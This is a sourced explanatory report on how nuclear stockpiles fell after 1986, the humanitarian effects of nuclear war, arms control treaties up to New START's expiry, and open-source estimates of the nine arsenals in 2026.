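# Nuclear Stockpiles Since the Cold War and the Harm Remaining Arsenals Could Do

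## Nuclear warheads and the ways they cause harm

Nuclear weapons get their explosive force from reactions in the nuclei of atoms. Nine states have them: Russia, the United States, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The world total of nuclear warheads, the explosive devices that missiles and bombs carry, peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, towards the end of the Cold War. By the start of 2026 it had fallen by more than four fifths, to about 12,187, of which about 9,745 were in military hands and available for use. These figures come from Kristensen, Korda and colleagues' *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (2025), a tally that the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation, keeps up to date.

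The total number of warheads is still shrinking, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they retired earlier. The number available for use has risen from a low of 9,272 in 2017, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). Kristensen and colleagues warn against comparing today's numbers with those of the 1950s, because present forces are far more capable. The harm those forces could do depends first on the power of each warhead.

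### Weapon types and yield

A fission weapon, or atomic bomb, releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei, such as those of uranium or plutonium. A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion to fuse hydrogen nuclei, and releases far more energy. These definitions come from the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered.

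A hydrogen bomb, or two-stage thermonuclear weapon, is also a large fission bomb. X-rays from the first explosion set off fusion in a second stage, and the neutrons from that fusion split many more heavy nuclei. This matters for people downwind because the radioactive fragments of split nuclei are the main component of fallout, according to *Basic Nuclear Physics and Weapons Effects*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Defense's official handbook.

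Yield is the energy that an explosion releases. It is measured by the amount of TNT that would release the same energy, in kilotons (thousands of tonnes) or megatons (millions of tonnes). The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in 1945 had a yield of about 15 kilotons. Most strategic warheads today have yields of about 100 kilotons or more. *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), the report of a meeting that the scientists' disarmament organisation Pugwash helped to convene, puts most of them above 100 kilotons. However, the most numerous US warhead, which submarines carry, has a yield of 90 kilotons, according to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Apart from a few low-yield types, US long-range missiles carry warheads of 90 to 455 kilotons and Russian ones carry warheads of 100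 to 800 kilotons. These yields are roughly 6 to 50 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, although the area of destruction grows more slowly than the yield.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Handbook 2020* (2020) classifies yields of 10 to 50 kilotons, a range that includes the Hiroshima bomb, as "medium" and yields of 50 to 500 kilotons as "high" in its glossary.

### How analysts sort warheads

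Counts of nuclear weapons differ widely depending on which warheads they include. Kristensen and Korda sort warheads by location and by how much work they would need before use.

| Category | Condition of the warhead | Part of the military stockpile? | Part of the total inventory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | On a missile, or at a base with operational forces | Yes | Yes |
| Stored | In central storage; needs some preparation, such as the fitting of components or loading on to a launcher | Yes | Yes |
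| Retired | Out of military service but still intact, awaiting dismantlement | No | Yes |
| Dismantled | In pieces | No | No |

The military stockpile consists of usable warheads, and the total inventory also includes retired ones. A bomb in a bunker at a bomber base counts as deployed even when no aircraft is carrying it. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, parts from dismantled warheads, including the nuclear material, may go into another warhead or into a strategic reserve.

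Nuclear weapons are also classified by purpose. Strategic weapons are long-range weapons for striking an enemy's homeland. The US carries them on land-based intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes as the nuclear triad. Non-strategic weapons, which many writers call tactical, have a shorter range and are meant for use on a battlefield or within a region. The distinction does not depend on yield. One US bomb, the B61-12, has settings from 0.3 to 50 kilotons, and Kristensen and Korda list it as strategic when it is assigned to a long-range bomber and as non-strategic when it is assigned to a fighter aircraft. Its highest setting has more than three times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. China regards all its nuclear weapons as strategic, but the US military calls China's medium- and intermediate-range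 missiles non-strategic.

By the same estimate, between 2,100 and 2,200 deployed warheads are on high alert. This means crews could launch them within minutes of a decision to do so, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Frequently Asked Questions about Hair-Trigger Alert*. The organisation campaigns against the practice, arguing that it raises the risk of an accidental or mistaken launch.

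### Deterrence and the choice of targets

Governments justify nuclear arsenals mainly as a way to deter attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. The threat is credible only if enough weapons would survive an enemy's first strike. This is the usual argument for putting missiles on submarines, which are hard to find.

Strategists disagree about what the retaliation should threaten. Countervalue targeting aims at an enemy's cities and industry, while counterforce targeting aims at its military forces and command structure. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), a US defence research institute, illustrates the countervalue approach with the "assured destruction" policy that Robert McNamara, then US defence secretary, declared in 1964. Under this policy, the United States would threaten to destroy 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Supporters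 of counterforce argue that a deterrent should threaten an opponent's military power and avoid cities as far as possible, for moral, legal and strategic reasons.

Attacks on military targets and attacks on cities can be hard to separate, because many military targets are in or near cities (Acton 2023, *Two Myths about Counterforce*). Russia's National Defense Control Center is in downtown Moscow, and the headquarters of China's missile force is in Beijing. The official US position is that it "will not intentionally target civilian populations", which leaves room for a strike on a military site inside a city. Acton is responding to four former US officials, including Keith Payne, who maintain that deliberate attacks on cities would still kill far more civilians than counterforce strikes. *Some Nuclear War Terms and Definitions*, a glossary for a University of Illinois course, states instead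 that most analyses find little difference in the end result. The difference depends heavily on how far a war escalates. Acton expects a government to spare cities in its opening strikes, to give its enemy a reason to do the same, but expects this restraint to break down over time.

Targeting policy also affects the size of arsenals. If a state plans to destroy its rivals' nuclear weapons, each weapon a rival adds is a reason to build more. Targeting policy affects alert levels too, since a government that fears an attack on its missiles may want to launch them before they are destroyed.

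### The chain of harm

A nuclear explosion injures people directly within seconds, and a large nuclear war could keep harming them for years through its effects on climate, food and trade. Military handbooks describe the early effects in detail. The National Academies review sets out a causal pathway for the later effects, from the explosions through fires and the atmosphere to crops and societies, but it leaves out the direct effects of radiation and fallout.

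The first effect is heat. The explosion creates a fireball of tens of millions of degrees, whose heat and light burn exposed skin and ignite buildings and vegetation far away. The U.S. Department of Defense expects heat to cause more casualties than any other effect when a warhead explodes in the air above a populated area on a clear day.

Blast follows as the expanding fireball pushes out a wall of dense air, which at first moves at several times the speed of sound. The pressure crushes buildings and can collapse lungs, and the wind that follows throws people and debris. In rain or fog, or when the warhead explodes at ground level, blast would probably cause the most casualties.

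During the first minute, the explosion also emits gamma rays and neutrons, known as prompt radiation. A dose of 4.5 gray (a unit of radiation absorbed by the body) kills about half of the people who receive it, even with medical help. Survivors have a higher risk of cancer for the rest of their lives.

Fallout consists of radioactive particles that fall after a nuclear explosion, and the amount near the target depends heavily on the height of the burst. In an air burst, the fireball does not touch the ground. It carries a few tonnes of debris high into the atmosphere, where winds spread the particles around the hemisphere for months, and most of their radioactivity decays before they land. A ground burst pulls up thousands of tonnes of soil or more, which is too heavy for the fireball to hold, so radioactive dust falls around the target and downwind and stays dangerous for weeks. Rain or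 snow can bring particles down sooner after an air burst by washing them out of the cloud. Planners normally choose bursts at or just below the surface for deeply buried targets, so a counterforce attack on bunkers could produce a great deal of local fallout even if it avoided cities.

Fires can outlast all of these immediate effects except fallout. Many separate fires may merge into a firestorm, a mass fire whose rising column of hot air draws in wind from every side. Whether this happens depends on how much there is to burn and how the fires behave.

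Burning cities produce soot, or black carbon, which is made of dark particles that absorb sunlight. If the soot rises into the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere above the weather, rain cannot wash it out, and it can stay there for years while winds spread it around the globe. Researchers measure the soot in teragrams (Tg), each equal to one million tonnes.

The soot blocks sunlight, so the surface cools and rainfall declines. The soot also disturbs the chemistry of the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In the 1980s, American and Soviet scientists described a severe form of this cooling and darkening, called nuclear winter. These effects require very large fires, so the choice of targets affects the climate as well as the number of people the explosions kill.

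Crops fail or yield less in cold, dim and dry growing seasons. The danger is greatest at high northern latitudes. Fish catches would also fall, limiting how much seafood could make up for the lost harvests. Famine follows where people can no longer get enough to eat from their harvests, markets or stored food.

The last link is the breakdown of trade and medical care. Food, fuel, medicines, vaccines and hospital equipment move through international supply chains, which the Pugwash workshop participants expected a nuclear war to disrupt for several years. Although this is the last link, medical care in a bombed city would collapse at once, because the explosion would kill or injure doctors and nurses along with their patients. The loss of trade would make any food shortage worse, since many countries could not import what they had failed to grow.

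### What "humanitarian consequences" covers

Diplomats and relief organisations use the phrase "humanitarian consequences" for what nuclear weapons do to people, as opposed to their effect on armies or the balance of power. It covers deaths and injuries, displacement from ruined or contaminated places, hunger, the loss of medical care, and long-term effects. The United Nations has appointed an Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of a Nuclear War to study local to planetary effects, from the first days after a war to the following decades. The panel is due to report in 2027, and its mandate includes public health, agriculture, ecosystems and the world economy.

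A nuclear war could also harm people in countries that took no part in it. Fallout can cross a border within days. Acton gives the example of a US attack on missile silos in the Chinese desert, whose fallout would kill people in Mongolia, Japan and both Koreas. Cooling and the loss of trade could reach much further, to countries with no nuclear weapons, no nuclear-armed allies and no targets on their territory.

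### Why confidence falls along the chain

The National Academies committee concluded that uncertainty always increases along the chain of effects from a nuclear war, however well researchers understand a single step, because the uncertainty in each estimate carries over into the next. To estimate famine deaths, researchers have to assume a war, a number of burning cities, a quantity of soot, a fall in temperature, a loss of harvest and a response by governments and traders. Nobody has observed that sequence, so they rely on substitutes such as wildfires, volcanic eruptions and past famines, which the committee regards as useful but imperfect.

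Estimates of immediate casualties draw on studies of Hiroshima, Nagasaki and many test explosions, but they still depend on assumptions about targets, weather and shelter. Warhead counts are more reliable, though less so for some countries than others. The United States has at times published the exact size of its stockpile, most recently in 2024. Estimates for Israel, the most secretive of the nine nuclear-armed states, rest on indirect evidence such as how much plutonium it has produced.

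## Treaty and dismantlement records: how stockpiles fell after 1986

The official record of the US decline is the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024), which lists the size of the military stockpile at the end of every fiscal year (30 September in recent decades) up to 2023 and the number of warheads the department dismantled each year from 1994. Russia has never released a comparable series, so outsiders reconstruct its stockpile history from treaty declarations, officials' remarks and US intelligence estimates.

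### The decline by period

The world total peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. The United States had 23,317 of them, down from its 1967 maximum of 31,255, and nearly all the rest were Soviet. Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's atomic energy minister, said in 1993 that the Soviet arsenal had reached 45,000 in 1986. Some later Western estimates are closer to 40,000, so the world peak is uncertain by several thousand warheads.

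Stockpiles changed little in the three years after 1986. The US still had 22,217 warheads when the Berlin Wall fell in late 1989, but four years later it had 11,511. The largest single-year cut, 5,300 warheads, came in the fiscal year that ended in September 1992. Russia's arsenal also shrank quickly, though nobody outside the country could count it. Estimates for 2000 were around 20,000 intact warheads, about half of them in reserve or awaiting dismantlement.

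After that the decline slowed. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimated a world total of more than 17,000 warheads, so about nine tenths of the fall since 1986 had happened by 2013. The table combines their figures with those of Kile and Kristensen for January 2018 and Kristensen and colleagues for 2026. From 2013 onwards the national figures include retired warheads.

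| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 23,317 (military stockpile only) | 40,000 to 45,000 | about 70,300 |
| 2000 | 10,577 (military stockpile only) | about 20,000 | more than 30,000 |
| 2013 | 7,700 | 8,500 | more than 17,000 |
| 2018 | 6,450 | 6,850 | about 14,500 |
| 2026 | 5,042 | 5,420 | 12,187 |

The Federation of American Scientists (2025) put the world total at 12,241 warheads in January 2025, 54 more than the total for January 2026. That difference is too small to mean much, because analysts revised their estimate of Russia's stockpile by more than 54 warheads in the meantime.

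### What each agreement limited

Kristensen and Norris point out that arms control agreements have traditionally not required countries to destroy warheads, and have not covered non-strategic warheads or warheads in storage. One reason is that satellites and inspectors can count missile silos, submarines and bombers, but a warhead is small enough to be hidden in any guarded bunker.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. By mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases, and kept a permanent post outside one missile plant in each country. The treaty did not apply to missiles launched from ships or aircraft,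 and it allowed each side to remove the nuclear device before destroying a missile.

The INF Treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia denied the accusation. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, report that debris photographed in Ukraine early this year confirmed that Russia had fired the 9M729 there.

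The deepest cuts in non-strategic weapons came without a treaty. In September 1991, weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, and would take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced similar steps in October, and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, added to them in January 1992. These "presidential nuclear initiatives" were political promises, and neither side inspected the other or had to exchange data.

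The United States has since cut its non-strategic weapons by more than 90 percent, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. Russia's record is disputed. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that Russia had failed to remove or destroy its shorter-range systems and had instead modernised and expanded them (DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). Russia has certainly modernised its missiles, but the claim of expansion fits poorly with the US government's own estimates of Russian non-strategic warheads. According to Kristensen and colleagues, those estimates fell from between 2,000 and 4,000 about fifteen years ago to between 1,000 and 2,000 in recent years. The lowest estimates for the Soviet Union in 1991 are around 12,000, so Russia seems to have withdrawn most of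 these warheads. Without inspections, no outsider can check whether it kept each of its promises.

START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, covered long-range weapons. Bush and Gorbachev signed it in July 1991, but it took effect only in December 1994, because the Soviet Union broke up in the meantime and left some of these weapons in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. All three agreed to return them to Russia. Ukraine was the last to agree, in 1994, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a US advocacy group.

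START I limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and to 6,000 "accountable" warheads. Missile warheads were counted by multiplying the number of missiles of each type by a fixed number of warheads assigned to that type. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, even if it could carry a dozen or more bombs. The count excluded stored warheads and non-strategic weapons. Each side checked the other through data exchanges, a dozen kinds of on-site inspection and shared recordings of missile flight tests. Both countries met the limits by December 2001, and the treaty expired in 2009. A successor, START II, would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, but it never took effect.

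In the Moscow Treaty of 2002, George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin agreed that each country would have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 strategic warheads on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire. The treaty had no inspections of its own and no agreed definition of which warheads to count. The US government counted only "operationally deployed" warheads, so a warhead that crews took off a missile and put in a bunker no longer counted toward the limit.

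New START replaced it. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed the treaty in April 2010, it took effect in February 2011, and both countries made the required reductions by February 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). It set three limits for each side:

- 1,550 deployed strategic warheads
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers
- 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not

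For missiles, New START replaced the START I formula with a count of the warheads actually on board. Inspectors could arrive at short notice, choose a missile and count the objects on its nose. The treaty allowed 18 inspections a year, and the two governments exchanged figures every six months. It did not cover stored or non-strategic warheads. According to DiNanno, it also did not constrain two new Russian weapons, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, ending inspections and data exchanges, but promised to respect the limits.

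### Why 1,550 was never the size of an arsenal

In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, on 540 launchers. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it now has about 4,400 usable warheads and 5,420 in all, which can be consistent with the declaration because that counted only deployed warheads.

Part of the gap between the treaty limit and Russia's total inventory comes from counting rules. New START counted one warhead for each deployed bomber, although Russian bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons. Kristensen and colleagues instead count the roughly 200 weapons they believe are at the bomber bases, because crews could load them quickly. Adding the roughly 1,596 warheads on missiles gives 1,796 deployed strategic warheads. Most of the gap consists of warheads that the treaty did not limit: about 810 strategic warheads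 in storage, about 1,794 non-strategic warheads, and about 1,020 that Russia has retired but not dismantled. The treaty limit was less than 30 percent of Russia's total inventory. The United States deploys about 1,670 strategic warheads and has another 1,930 in reserve.

Reserve warheads matter because many missiles carry fewer warheads than they could. If Russia abandoned the New START limits, it could in theory increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 percent without building new warheads. Kristensen and colleagues expect that arming bombers would take hours or days, while loading submarines could take months and changing the load on every land-based missile could take several years. The United States could also deploy more of its reserve warheads, and DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament that the country could draw on its "non-deployed nuclear capacity" if the president ordered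 it.

### From retirement to dismantlement

A US warhead in the military stockpile is either active or inactive. Active warheads contain a bottle of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion. Half of the tritium decays in about twelve years, so technicians must replace it regularly. Inactive warheads are stored in a depot without their tritium bottles. When the military retires a warhead, it takes the weapon off its delivery system and hands responsibility to the Department of Energy.

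Retired warheads then go to the Pantex Plant near Amarillo, Texas, where workers separate the high explosive from the pit, the plutonium core of the first stage. The second stage goes to the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Years can pass between a warhead's retirement and its dismantlement.

The US Department of Energy dismantled 12,088 warheads between 1994 and 2023, nearly a third of them in the first three years. It dismantled 1,393 in 1995 but only 69 in 2023, when about 2,000 retired warheads were still awaiting dismantlement. At the 2023 rate, dismantling those would take about 29 years. The Federation of American Scientists' *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency* attributes the slowdown to dismantlement becoming a lower priority.

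The world total of 12,187 is probably several hundred warheads too low, unless US dismantlement has sped up sharply. Before the Energy Department released its figure of 2,000 retired US warheads, the federation had estimated 1,336, and its table for 2026 still has only 1,342. To get from 2,000 to 1,342, the department would have had to dismantle around 300 warheads a year since 2023, more than four times that year's rate. The official figure is consistent with an independent estimate by Kristensen and Norris that about 3,000 retired US warheads were awaiting dismantlement in 2013. Over the next ten years the stockpile shrank by 1,056 and the department dismantled 2,136, which leaves about 1,920.

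Much less is known about Russia. Kristensen and colleagues think it dismantles between 50 and 200 retired warheads a year, but they say few details are public. Their estimate of Russia's retired warheads fell from about 4,000 in 2013 to about 1,020 in 2026. That is an average drop of roughly 230 a year, so either dismantlement has slowed or the 2013 figure was too high.

### Plutonium cores and reactor fuel

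Dismantling a warhead does not destroy its nuclear material. Pantex stores roughly 20,000 pits from dismantled warheads, more than the number of intact warheads worldwide, and Y-12 may hold up to 4,000 second stages. Plutonium-239, the main ingredient of a pit, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so the metal will remain usable in weapons for longer than any government can plan. Rebuilding warheads from old pits would take years at a few specialised plants, so the stored pits are better seen as a reserve of material than as a hidden arsenal.

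In 2000 the United States and Russia each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of surplus weapons plutonium, enough for several thousand warheads. Russia suspended the agreement in 2016 and withdrew from it in 2025, before either country had disposed of anything close to that amount.

Uranium was easier to dispose of. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia took 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium out of its weapons programme and diluted it with less enriched uranium until it was suitable for power stations but useless for bombs. An American company bought the diluted uranium until shipments ended in 2013, and for much of that time the fuel produced about a tenth of US electricity. Officials equated the 500 tonnes with 20,000 warheads by assuming 25 kilograms in each. That figure is a conversion rather than a count of weapons, because American monitors followed the uranium through the Russian processing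 plants but did not watch workers take the warheads apart. This is the one large step in this history that a government could not reverse just by taking material out of storage, because Russia would have to enrich the uranium again.

### How much of the decline the treaties caused

Kristensen and colleagues write that the overwhelming majority of the decline happened in the 1990s, though government officials often credit it to current or recent arms control agreements. The US figures can be used to check this timing year by year, at least for one side.

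Between 1986 and 2023 the US stockpile shrank by 19,569 warheads. Half of that reduction came in fiscal years 1991 to 1993, before START I was in force. While the United States and Russia were carrying out START I, from late 1994 to 2001, the US stockpile fell by only about 450 warheads because the military kept the warheads it removed from missiles.

After the reductions of the 1990s, the United States made a second large cut between 2002 and 2007, when its stockpile fell from 10,457 to 5,709 warheads. This was about a quarter of the whole reduction since 1986. The Moscow Treaty was in force for most of that period but did not require the cut, since it set no limit on stored warheads. George W. Bush had decided in 2004 to reduce the entire stockpile by nearly half. From 2011 to 2018, while the United States was meeting its New START limits, the stockpile fell by about 1,300.

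Treaties may have contributed even to cuts they did not require. Bush made his 1991 announcement two months after signing START I, and it included taking missiles off alert that the treaty was going to eliminate anyway. A warhead has no purpose once its missile is about to be scrapped, so limits on launchers can lead a government to retire warheads that no treaty mentions. The INF inspections had also given each side evidence that the other kept its word, and it is hard to say whether Bush or Gorbachev would have given up so much without that experience.

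But the end of the Cold War led to both the treaties and the cuts. Once Soviet forces were leaving central Europe, thousands of artillery shells and short-range missiles no longer had targets. The evidence for the federation's narrower point about recent agreements is strong. Treaties strongly influenced how many strategic weapons stood ready to launch and how much each side knew about the other, but had much less influence on how many warheads existed.

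### The end of New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin had proposed that both sides keep to the central limits for another year. Donald Trump called this a "good idea", but the US government never formally replied (Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Six days after the treaty expired, Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, told the Russian parliament that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did.

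The US government has made no matching promise. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said on 17 February that he knew of no informal agreement to observe the limits, according to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster. DiNanno gave the administration's main argument, that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026" because China's arsenal was growing with no limits or declarations. He also objected that New START covered almost all deployed US weapons but only a fraction of Russia's.

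Outsiders cannot easily judge whether Russia kept to the warhead limit. The US State Department concluded that Russia probably exceeded it towards the end of 2025, but not by a large amount, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026). According to Kristensen and colleagues, Russia appears to have stayed within the limit. The disagreement involves small numbers, and the inspections that could have resolved it stopped years ago.

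Since the treaty ended, analysts can no longer start from declared totals and work backwards to a breakdown by missile and base. They now depend on satellite images, official statements and Russian media, and since invading Ukraine, Russia has blocked outside access to several websites they used. Kristensen and colleagues expect to become less confident in their estimates of Russian forces each year. Britain stopped publishing its warhead numbers in 2021, and France announced in early 2026 that it would do the same.

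Diplomacy resumed at the highest level in November 2026 but has achieved little so far. Xi Jinping, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November, the first meeting of its kind. In Xinhua's text of the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but set no limits, dates or agenda. The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well, according to *Рябков* (2026) in the Russian business daily Kommersant.

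A week before the summit, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) cited a Hong Kong newspaper's report that the three governments were discussing limits on artificial intelligence in nuclear arsenals. The declaration does not mention the subject.

Daryl Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, a US group that favours disarmament. In its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he called the result "useful but woefully insufficient". He noted that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without any tangible result on disarmament. He wants all five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START.

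China's position is the main obstacle to the three-way deal Washington wants. In February its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said China would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage" because its forces were not on the same scale as those of the United States and Russia (Fortune (2026)). That position may be shifting, since Xi's statement before the summit left out China's usual demand that the other two first make deep cuts, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But on the same morning, Trump told Fox News that Chinese officials had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to China's build-up. That would be more than half of the US military stockpile.

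## Open-source estimates: what arsenals hold in 2026

Most public figures for today's nuclear arsenals come from one small team, the Nuclear Information Project at the Federation of American Scientists, run by Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda. Kristensen and Korda also write the chapter on nuclear forces in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and the federation works with Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation, on the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. The federation, SIPRI and the Monitor all put the world total for 2026 at 12,187 warheads, but their estimates are not independent of one another.

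### How outsiders count warheads

Warheads are easy to hide, so analysts begin with the missiles, submarines and aircraft that would carry them. Commercial satellite images show silos, submarine piers, airfields and the bases of mobile launchers. Parades, official videos and flight tests give clues to which missiles a country has. Analysts then estimate how many launchers of each type have a nuclear role, how many warheads each one carries and how many more are in storage.

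The estimate for China by Kristensen and Korda shows how much judgement this involves.

| Chinese force | Launchers | Assumption | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-31B missiles for the new silo fields | 320 | Fewer than half have a warhead | 150 |
| Mobile DF-31A/AG missiles | 104 | One each | 104 |
| Mobile DF-26 intermediate-range missiles | 300 | One third have a nuclear role | 100 |
| Mobile DF-41 missiles | 28 | Three each | 84 |
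| Older DF-5 silo missiles | 23 | Five each on 12 of them, one on the rest | 71 |
| Submarine missiles | 72 | One each | 72 |
| Bombers | 20 | One each | 20 |
| Missiles nearing service | – | Warheads already made | 19 |
| **Total** | | | **620** |

If half of the DF-26 launchers had a nuclear role, the total would rise by 50. The silo figure is even less certain, because it depends partly on an American estimate. The Pentagon put China's stockpile in the "low 600s" at the end of 2024. In their July update, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) could reproduce that number from the forces they could observe only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. They settled on 620, assuming that China has already made many warheads for missiles it is still deploying.

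Analysts can also estimate how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium a country has made, which limits how many warheads it could have built. Pandey's *India May Have 190 Nuclear Warheads, More Weapon Systems In Development* (2026) reports the federation's September estimate that India's plutonium could supply 140 to 225 warheads. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, puts India's military plutonium at 0.56 to 0.9 tonnes, which works out to about 4 kilograms per warhead. The estimate of 190 warheads falls within the range of 140 to 225. Of these 190, more than 160 are for launchers already in service and the rest are for missiles in production, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India's Nuclear Arsenal Estimated at 190 Warheads* (2026).

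This method is of little use for the largest arsenals. The panel's estimate of Russia's weapons uranium is uncertain by 120 tonnes either way. At 25 kilograms per warhead, that margin is enough for 4,800 warheads, more than Russia's whole military stockpile.

Analysts fill some of the gaps with documents. French budget papers indicate that France still has an older version of its submarine missile, probably in reserve. Documents leaked in December 2025 indicated that Russia was producing a longer-range version of its Iskander missile, which can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. The analysts check each point against several sources and talk privately to officials where they can. Even so, Kristensen and colleagues warn that governments and researchers often repeat each other's numbers without saying so, and that the US military tends to prefer worst-case estimates.

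Satellite images have limits too. At a depot near Asipovichy in Belarus, they show new fences, high-security garages, a rail transfer site and air defences, all typical of a nuclear storage site. The Belarusian president says dozens of Russian warheads are in his country, but as of January 2026 no public image had proved that any were there.

### North Korea: from uranium to warheads

Counting launchers does not work well for North Korea. Kristensen and Korda list about a dozen types of missile that might carry a nuclear warhead, but they can estimate the number of launchers for only two. There is also no public evidence that North Korea has a working warhead for its intercontinental missiles. Analysts therefore start their estimates with the country's nuclear material.

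North Korea makes plutonium in a small reactor at Yongbyon. It reportedly declared 37 kilograms in 2008, and the panel believes it has unloaded plutonium from the reactor three times since then. It used some of the plutonium in its six nuclear tests. The panel estimates that about 40 kilograms remain, enough for about ten warheads at 4 kilograms each.

Uranium is the larger and less certain part of North Korea's fissile material. The country showed foreign visitors an enrichment plant at Yongbyon in 2010, and it probably has at least one more. Nobody outside the country knows how much these plants have produced. The panel estimates that North Korea had 330 to 1,860 kilograms of highly enriched uranium at the start of 2025. At 25 kilograms per warhead, that is enough for 13 to 74 warheads.

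Adding the plutonium gives a range of about 23 to 84 warheads. The usual figure of about 90 is slightly higher, which implies that North Korea needs less material per warhead or has made more of it than the panel thinks. The Federation of American Scientists' *North Korean Nuclear Weapons, 2024* estimated that the country had enough material for "up to 90" warheads and had assembled around 50. The 2026 estimate is enough material for at least 90 warheads, with about 60 assembled.

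The gap between 90 and 60 is a judgement, since outsiders cannot see assembled warheads, and it also depends on which kinds North Korea is building. Kristensen and Korda think that nearly all its warheads are lower-yield fission weapons and only a few are thermonuclear. *Fissile Material and Nuclear Force Structure in North Korea*, from the British defence institute RUSI, suggests that the country might aim for 25 to 35 thermonuclear warheads for distant targets and 80 to 200 smaller ones for regional use. Scarce material would force it to choose between the two.

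Other estimates vary widely:

- Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, spoke in April of "a few dozen warheads", according to Gulf Times' *Why North Korea's nuclear arsenal is a growing worry*.
- Donald Trump said in August that North Korea had 57, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update* (2026).
- Lee Sang-kyu of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, a South Korean research body, estimated 127 to 150 in November 2025, according to Asia News Network's *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* (2025).

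Asia Business Daily's *First U.S. President to Publicly Address Issue... Possibility of Including Tactical Nukes* (2026) points out that Trump's number is close to those of the research groups. His number would strongly support theirs if it came from US intelligence, but he may have been repeating a public estimate. At 25 kilograms of uranium per warhead, Lee's figure would require around three tonnes, far above the panel's upper limit. He based it on production rates and recent expansion, so he may be assuming more enrichment, less uranium in each weapon, or both.

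All of these numbers are likely to rise. In March 2026 the IAEA reported a new building at Yongbyon that resembles a known enrichment plant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs*. A month later the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency called the building a probable additional enrichment facility.

### The nine arsenals

The table gives SIPRI's estimates for January 2026. Total inventory includes about 2,442 retired warheads, which belong to Russia (1,020), the United States (1,342) and France (80).

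| Country | Deployed | Stored | Military stockpile | Total inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 178 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
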